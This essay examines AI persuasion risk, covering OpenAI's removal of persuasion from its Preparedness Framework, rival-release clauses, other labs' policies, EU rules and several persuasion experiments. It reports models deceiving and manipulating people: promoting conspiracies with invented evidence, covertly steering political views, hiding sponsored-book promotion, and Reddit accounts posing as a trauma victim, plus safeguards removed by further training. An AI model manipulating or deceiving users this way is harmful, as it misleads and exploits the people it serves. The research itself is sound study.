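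Persuasion has the most trouble meeting the remaining requirement, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Manipulation usually works gradually, people can change their minds again, and banks can refund some victims. A large harm that builds up over ten years would fail the criterion if society could still remedy it. Some harms could still qualify, since countries seldom rerun elections and a suicide can't be undone. The possibility of a remedy also helps little if covert influence goes unnoticed for years.

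Persuasion therefore most clearly fails the requirements that harm be severe, given models' current abilities, and that it be instantaneous or irremediable. Neither failure depends on the claim that someone else would manipulate people anyway. Removing persuasion is better understood as reserving the framework for sudden disasters than as applying the no-difference argument.

OpenAI could still have kept persuasion under observation by placing it on a second list, of research categories, created for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to this list in the same revision but left persuasion out, and the document gives no separate reason. The research category for long-range autonomy does cover a model's ability to carry out social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving up access or information.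 OpenAI had tested this ability as part of persuasion in 2023.

### The critics and a defence

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, thought the downgrade was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. Radsch's point is hard to fit into a framework whose threshold starts at thousands of deaths. A model might have almost no effect on the average adult and a terrible effect on a few hundred teenagers, and still fall below it.

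Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems get closer to posing them. The timing of OpenAI's decision fits that worry, because its models had reached medium risk and the next grade, high, would have blocked a release. But the timing doesn't show why OpenAI acted, and the gap between medium and high was large.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excuses OpenAI. No such response could cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. Mowshowitz added that the whole point of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI already does this in areas like biology and cybersecurity, which its 2025 framework tracks even though it says the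 company's most advanced models aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks there. So the fact that no model is close to the old critical grade for persuasion isn't a good reason to stop tracking it.

An AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the change. The researcher thought it reasonable to address malicious persuasion through terms of service because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambivalent than, for example, help with a chemical weapon. Goldman and Kahn mention a study in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A rule against fraud would still allow that use, whereas a cap on persuasive ability would restrict it along with fraud.

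This is a good argument for having rules on use, but those rules have gaps that tests before release could partly fill. A company can investigate only the misuse it detects, and it can detect misuse only after it has begun. OpenAI does find some, and its *Safety* page lists an October 2026 report on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI, but nobody can count the operations it missed. The open-weight company in the example could write similar terms of service but could not monitor what people did with the model on their own computers.

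Tracking a capability also gives a company a reason to stop. OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 after assessing the level of cyber capability that its upcoming system Astra could reach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A surprising result on persuasion would not trigger a similar pause, because OpenAI's framework no longer has a threshold for persuasion.

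### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The "Marginal risk" clause covers cases where a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI makes a replacement claim, reasoning that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has done this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions.

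- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Goldman and Kahn wrote that under the clause OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The text is narrower than their summary, since it permits weaker safeguards but not a release without any, and it requires evidence about the rival.

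The demand for evidence would rule out the developer's excuse in the example, which rests on a forecast that an open-weight model will arrive in three months. OpenAI's clause applies only once the rival has acted and OpenAI has confirmed it. A company under this rule could lower its own safeguards only after the open-weight model was released and the company had checked how well protected it was.

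The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI does not define a meaningful increase. Small adjustments could therefore add up, as they do with a moving baseline. OpenAI must acknowledge each change publicly, which would at least let outsiders notice the accumulation. It must also stay more protective than the rival, but this means the rival's level of protection sets the minimum.

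OpenAI's framework also allows the same reasoning, with fewer conditions, in the ordinary review of a release. When the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, among other factors. The three conditions apply when OpenAI adjusts its required safeguards because of a rival, and the framework does not repeat them for this review. The committee could therefore judge a set of safeguards sufficient partly because competitors have worse ones, without OpenAI announcing that anything has changed.

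The clause does not apply to persuasion, because it covers only tracked categories and persuasion is no longer one. The clause is an exception to a requirement for safeguards, and this framework no longer sets any such requirement for persuasion. Removing the category therefore gave OpenAI more freedom than the clause could have. OpenAI could release a much more persuasive model without showing that a rival had one or acknowledging a change in its standards.

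### Anthropic on pausing alone

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic treats safety as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe than if the careful developer had not paused.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival creates a 3% chance. Risks this small add up to roughly 4%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival takes over its customers and staff, the rival's risk might rise to 3.5%, which is still less than the original total. The pause makes the world less safe only if the rival's risk rises by more than one percentage point.

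A careful developer that paused might lose its influence over regulators and industry standards, and its safety research might suffer if it depends on having the newest models. But a pause might also encourage others to slow down. Anyone who relies on the argument against pausing has to estimate these effects, and a company whose income depends on not pausing has an interest in the answer.

The same comparison applies to the persuasive model. If the developer withholds it, some fraudsters will move to services with less fraud detection, where they may do more damage per person than they would have with the developer's model. Others will give up or have less success. To justify release, the developer would need to know that the extra damage done by those who move exceeds the damage prevented among the rest.

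Anthropic's policy provides for marginal risk analysis, which estimates how much the company's own conduct adds to the risk given what other developers are doing. Two safeguards limit its use as an excuse. Anthropic must acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, even if its own contribution is small. The company's board must also approve any decision to go ahead in which the analysis plays a major role.

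The acknowledgement addresses a weakness of marginal reasoning. The developers of the ten equal models in the earlier example could each truthfully report a tiny contribution, and readers might never learn how large the total was. Requiring developers to report the total as well would prevent this, but it would not reduce the harm. Board approval makes it harder for a product team to decide alone, but a board also has commercial reasons to accept the argument.

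Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks and does not list persuasion as a threshold. The developer could use the policy's reasoning, but a modest gain in persuasiveness would not trigger the analysis under such a policy.

### Google's threshold and Meta's test of uniqueness

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale.

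Under this definition, the harm must be both additional to what already occurs and large in absolute terms. A model that repeats the manipulation already online would not meet the definition, and neither would one that adds a few thousand fraud victims. The developer's slightly more persuasive model would very likely not meet it either.

Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. Its experiment compared the model with flashcards as well as with an earlier model, so a large gain over ordinary written arguments could have triggered an alert even if competitors' models were equally good. Google considers rivals' models later, when it decides how much risk a release adds to what similar public models already allow. This order helps because the company finds out how dangerous the model is before it argues about whether the availability of other models excuses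 that danger.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, includes the no-difference argument in its threshold for critical risk. A model counts as critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that leads to catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its own five criteria, and both require something net new.

The word "uniquely" is a problem when several models are equally capable. Suppose two companies each release a model that would let a small group carry out the same attack. If each model is compared with the other, neither uniquely enables the attack, even though it was impossible before either was released. As in the case of the two gunmen, each company could point to the other. Comparing both models with the tools of an earlier year avoids this problem, because each then enables something nobody could do before.

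Meta softened the test by adding a lower threshold, called "high", for models that would significantly help bring about such a scenario without fully enabling it. Meta would not release a model at that level until it had reduced the risk. But the framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so it gives no more guidance on persuasion than OpenAI's does.

### Harmful manipulation in European rules

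European regulation brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published policies. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how signatories can comply. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that a draft of the Code made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. The final Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks.

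The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and emphasises long conversations in which people can't tell that someone is influencing them. For each of the four risks the Code specifies, a company must define levels of risk, or use other criteria if levels are unsuitable, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before it puts the model on the market.

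OpenAI responded in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how it meets the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. For the other three risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it estimates the severity and probability of harm and sets out three tiers each. It gives no such estimates for manipulation because OpenAI is "still in the early stages of developing an approach", and it has no tiers for that risk, only a statement that the approach is exploratory.

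OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before it. This is plausible for influence operations, because the same text can be an honest campaign leaflet or part of a deception, depending on who sends it and under what name, and a laboratory test can't observe that. The reason is weaker for a model that manipulates its own users. That manipulation appears in the model's replies, so experimenters can look for it before release, as Google did when it counted manipulative cues.

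A company that only monitors also can't say beforehand what result would stop a release. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it has published no such level for manipulation, so a reader can't tell how persuasive a model would have to be before the company held it back.

The new document sets a lower bar for severe harm than the 2025 framework. Its systemic risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If each victim lost $2,000, reaching $1 billion would take 500,000 victims, which is a large number but no longer an absurd one. The "single incident" requirement is harder to meet, since half a million separate frauds by thousands of unconnected criminals would probably not count as one incident, though a scam run by one organisation might.

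OpenAI may change its position again. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Axios reported changes concerning security, alignment and closer monitoring during development, but mentioned none concerning persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, still applied the existing version's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company's safety news from 7 October to 9 November includes a revised Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework.

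## How persuasive current models are in experiments

Publicly available AI models change more minds in text conversations than champion debaters do. This sets a high baseline for the developer in the example, whose release adds only the persuasive ability its model has beyond existing ones. Researchers have measured the difference between AI and human persuaders quite well, but they know much less about the differences between models.

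### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

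| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. The debaters moved them less, even though they had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then moved opinions by one point more than before, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

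Coaching human debaters did not eliminate the AI's lead over them, but the lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

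In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading limits the effect of propaganda a year before an election, but it hardly matters for fraud, because the victim only needs to stay convinced until the money arrives.

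### What made earlier models more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults to find out how model size, further training and prompting affect persuasiveness.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also finds that more capable models persuade better. But Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained further using their own methods.

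Further training could matter more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Using a hundred times as much computing power would add only an estimated 3.2 points. A routine update can therefore increase persuasiveness more than a much larger new model would, and a company that reviews only its major releases could miss the increase.

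Prompting a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

One result supports the replacement claim. Researchers had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added less than one point on average to the companies' own models, so it narrowed the gap between a small free model and the leading ones. However, the researchers had trained the second model on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. A state could collect data like that, but a small-time scammer probably couldn't.

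The most persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Making a model more persuasive may therefore also increase the harm done each time it persuades someone, because more of what that person comes to believe is false.

### How much frontier models differ

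Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The first experiment, in August 2025, compared four of the models with a video campaign advertisement supporting lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The increase ranged from 18.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The chatbots' average advantage over the video, 6.8 points, was nearly twice the 3.6-point gap between the best and worst chatbots.

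The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, since the video lasted at most a minute and a conversation takes longer. Using data from an earlier study, Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect of an advertisement opposing a higher minimum wage at 5.9 points, whereas the chatbots averaged 13.6.

Newer models came out soon after the first experiment began, so the researchers ran a second one in November 2025, without advertisements. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view on one of the same two policies. Some chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and others had the 2025 study's instruction about facts and evidence.

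| Model | Average effect (percentage points) | With the plain instruction | With the instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first on average and Grok last, as in August. But these averages are imprecise, with standard errors of three to five points, because the effects varied a lot between issues and between sides of the argument. The results for the minimum wage alone are more precise. Claude's 6.0-point lead over Grok there is too large to put down to chance, but GPT-5's 0.9-point lead over Gemini 3 could easily be chance.

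The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the other. Its two results differ by 9.4 points, while the averages for the best and worst models differ by 6.9. Whether the developer's model is "slightly more persuasive than any now available" may therefore depend on what customers tell it to do. A fraudster who finds a better prompt for an old model could gain more than one who buys access to the new model and prompts it poorly.

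These differences also suggest that frontier models aren't interchangeable. For a propagandist, Grok is only a partial substitute for Claude because it changes fewer minds per conversation.

### Persuasion in a bookshop

Five models looked much more alike at selling books. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

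When an ordinary search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book. The share was similar, at 26.8%, when a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books. The chatbots' most effective techniques seem to have been raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly, rather than praising the sponsored ones.

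Warning participants did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a promoted book. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, the rate fell to 40.7%, but fewer than 15% of participants noticed any bias.

Two of the five models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, were open-weight, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between any of the models. This is good evidence for replacement in online shopping, because a retailer that wanted to steer its customers could already have done so with a free model. However, only about 80 people talked to each model under the instruction to promote sponsored books, so two models would need to differ by roughly 15 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The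 experiment rules out very large differences, but the developer's "slightly more persuasive" model could easily have an advantage too small to detect.

### Accuracy instructions and refusals

The harm a persuasive model does also depends on what it refuses to do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers told some chatbots to argue for the theory and others against it.

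The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed through further training. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, so it was about as persuasive for the false side as for the true one. The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, and raised belief by 11.9 points.

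The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing for a conspiracy fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while arguing against one worked almost as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against it. In the others, it still misled people somewhat by choosing facts that seemed to support the theory and leaving out their context.

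The last experiment compared four newer models with their usual safeguards, but with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the conspiracy | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and it refused in another 16% of conversations. The three models that mostly complied differed by at most 7 points, but GPT-5.2 was 30 points below the lowest of them. Its safeguards made far more difference than the choice between the other three.

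The developer in the example can choose how its model responds to requests to deceive, though it has been treating the harm as a fixed consequence of release. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that a company can make a very capable model mostly refuse such requests. Costello and colleagues also found that the accuracy instruction did little to reduce honest persuasion, which weakens the excuse that safeguards would make the product useless.

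The developer can still argue that safeguards make no difference, since a propagandist whom GPT-5.2 refused could have used any of the other three models. As with releases, this defence is weaker for harm to a chatbot's own users, who aren't looking for a model that will lie.

Instructing a model to be accurate is a limited safeguard. The researchers put their instruction in the system prompt, the background instructions that a business customer normally controls, and a fraudster would leave it out. The developer would instead have to train the behaviour into the model and stop customers from training it out. Keeping the parameters private isn't enough to stop them, since GPT-4o's parameters were private and the researchers still obtained a version without safeguards. Even a robust accuracy rule would not stop a campaign that misled people with true statements.

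Costello and colleagues also found that the damage was reversible. When a chatbot corrected the false claims straight afterwards, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Outside an experiment, a chatbot that has misled someone is unlikely to correct its false claims.

### Ability and willingness

Refusals also make it harder to say which model is the most persuasive. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In most of the tests, another AI model played the person to be persuaded. The tested models were asked to make honest arguments in some tests, and to defend a false claim or play a con artist in others.

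Seven models came first on at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship), and among the five most capable models the average was zero.

Part of the explanation is that a score combines how well a model persuades with how often it tries. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write in support of false claims, it corrected the claim 64% of the time, which gave it a low score. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A fraudster who found a way to stop it from correcting false claims would have one of the most persuasive models in the test for spreading them.

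A developer that finds its model no more persuasive than a rival's should check whether the model attempted to persuade. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question and reporting refusals separately. They also point out that developers can measure ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training. Outsiders usually see only the released version, so they may underestimate what the model could do without its safeguards.

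### What an experiment can show about one release

The developer could measure what its model adds by randomly assigning people to that model or the best rival, with both models given the same instructions. This would compare the two directly, unlike a contest with champion debaters. But an experiment of ordinary size would probably miss a slight improvement, as with Google's comparison of successive Gemini models.

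Even a precise result would apply only to the setting the developer tested. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that its influence varied by country and across public policy, finance and health. They also found that using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so the developer can't estimate harm by counting those techniques.

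A gain on an opinion scale may not carry over to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that, in experiments with 14,779 people, AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but it found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated. A model that moves opinions one point further might therefore get no more signatures, or many more. The most relevant experiment would test whether more pensioners lose their savings to scams run with a new model than with an older one, but it would be unethical to run.

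The experiments count against the strongest version of flat response. Participants in 2025 and 2026 already lived with an internet full of manipulation, and a single conversation still changed their minds. The AI also persuaded them better at full speed than at human speed, so they had not reached the limit of what they would respond to. But they heard one persuader at a time, with nobody arguing the other side. A direct test of flat response would expose the same people to ten AI campaigns on one issue and check whether the tenth still had an effect.

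Most of these researchers also paid their participants to have the conversation. That matters because *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one open conversation in a survey had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The experiments measure the effect of a conversation that somebody has agreed to have. To estimate the harm of a release from this, the developer would also need to know how many such conversations its customers could start, and how many of those would have taken place with another model anyway.

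## Whether more persuasive models mean more influence in practice

Researchers who doubt that AI will greatly increase manipulation mostly start from the fact that a message can't persuade people who never read it. They accept that models have become better at changing minds, but think AI has made it only a little easier to get people to listen. If they are right, the developer in the example could argue that online manipulation is saturated in practice, whatever the results of experiments that pay participants for their attention.

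### Why better content may change little

In 2023, when many people feared that language models would flood the internet with false stories, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already abundant, most people paid them little attention, and the minority who wanted them had plenty to read. They therefore expected that more false stories, or better-written ones, would change little.

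In September 2026 Simon accepted that current models are very persuasive in experiments but kept the core of the argument. Simon had already pointed to the difficulty of getting attention, and now added that changing a view someone already holds is even harder.

Propagandists also need to reach an audience through channels it finds credible. KQED reported in 2024 that Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, thought AI helped propagandists write more and translate better, but didn't help them distribute the results credibly. Credible distribution takes established accounts, a publication with readers, or a source people already trust.

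Many people don't want to talk politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal Science, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to.

These obstacles add to the cost of winning votes. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating text is so cheap that the model probably accounts for little of this cost, in which case making it free would hardly lower the total.

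The cost would fall, however, if the model persuaded more of the people it reached. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people, 1% of them start a conversation, and 5% of those change their vote. The campaign wins 500 votes. With a model that changes 10% more minds per conversation, it wins 550. The total is small because 99% of people ignored the campaign, but it still grows in proportion to the model's persuasiveness.

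So scarce attention is a good reason to think that cheaper content adds little, but a much weaker reason to think the same of more persuasive content, which the developer in the example is about to supply.

Scarce attention could also cause saturation if campaigns compete for the same listeners. If only 10,000 people are willing to discuss an issue, and existing campaigns already talk to all of them, a new campaign can only take listeners from the others, so the number of people exposed to manipulation stays the same. A more persuasive model could still do more damage in each conversation.

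### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT or Claude and gave it to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants had four weeks to get used to it, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

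- The control group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- A second group got a chatbot with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation, it argued against the participant's existing view.
- A third group kept the ordinary chatbot, and then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

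The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but participants decided what to talk about.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument in a conversation (words) | 54 | 212 |

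The 1-point shift could easily be chance. The first row combines three questions and is more sensitive, and the covert effect there is barely distinguishable from zero.

Participants rarely encountered the covert arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the second group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. The researchers had chosen the topic because it comes up naturally when people discuss money and work, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups.

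The arguments also had little effect on the people who did encounter them. The secret instruction raised the share of participants who heard at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as those in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was 0.034. Limited exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, and the arguments' weaker effect on the people who heard them reduced it by a further factor of more than five.

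Forgetting may explain some of that weakness. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic within a day of the final survey, though these people were not randomly selected. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This is consistent with extra exposure having no effect, but two passing remarks in eight weeks are too few to show that people have reached a point where more persuasion stops working.

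The open conversation still changed many minds, as in the laboratory experiments. Covert steering also worked better when the conversation was about the subject it was meant to influence. In a separate test, the researchers told participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to praise social media to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

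A company that wanted a bigger effect could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but its users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it any less during the experiment.

Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so the effect might be smaller on abortion or in a presidential election. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, though, and the effect might be larger if a company also trained its model to be more persuasive or fed it biased sources.

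The experiment did not compare a more persuasive model with a less persuasive one, so it can't show how much influence the developer's improvement would add. A slightly better model might make little difference when it has only about 54 words to persuade someone in a conversation about something else. The result also concerns a company that manipulates its own users on a political question. It may not apply to a fraudster who has bought access to a model and can have it raise the subject of money with the victim.

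Rare opportunities to influence people can still add up on a popular chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. At that rate, a chatbot with 50 million conversations a day would receive about 5,000 such requests daily.

### Looking for AI persuasion in the world

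Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuades better than the best humans, and every political campaign and intelligence agency can buy it, its effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them outside experiments. Tadepalli's explanation, which is close to Simon's, is that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen."

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the lab experiments. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include attracting attention and building relationships, and places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional.

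The lack of evidence counts more against large effects than small ones. If AI were moving national elections by 20 points, somebody would have noticed, but a shift of 1 point would be very hard to see. Velez and colleagues had advantages that an analyst of an ordinary election lacks: they surveyed more than 2,300 of their participants every week, had a randomised control group, and knew exactly which chatbots were trying to persuade people. Their weekly surveys still detected no effect.

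Covert operations are also designed to escape notice. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russians used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and that this revealed information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Observers had already seen some of the campaigns' results, but they could still have missed the AI's part if the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

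AI did persuade people unusually well in one real-world case. Linch describes a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts performed at about the 98th percentile of real users. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of discussion. The model therefore did better in the field than in the test, unlike the covert chatbot, which did much worse.

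In the Reddit study, the model invented identities for itself, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, since a real manipulator would lie too. The setting was unusually favourable, though, because everyone who posted on the forum had asked to hear opposing arguments. The study therefore fits the attention argument, since persuasive ability turns into influence where people have already agreed to listen.

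In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch objects to inferring much about the future from current models, expecting that AI could soon be much better than any human at manipulation and social influence. If that includes attracting attention and building relationships, the obstacles that limit today's models might not limit later ones. This objection matters little when judging a slight improvement released this month, but it matters more when judging a series of releases over several years.

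### Influence operations that used AI

Propaganda was cheap and plentiful before language models. Around the 2016 American election, a 400-person team at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about what impact this had, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

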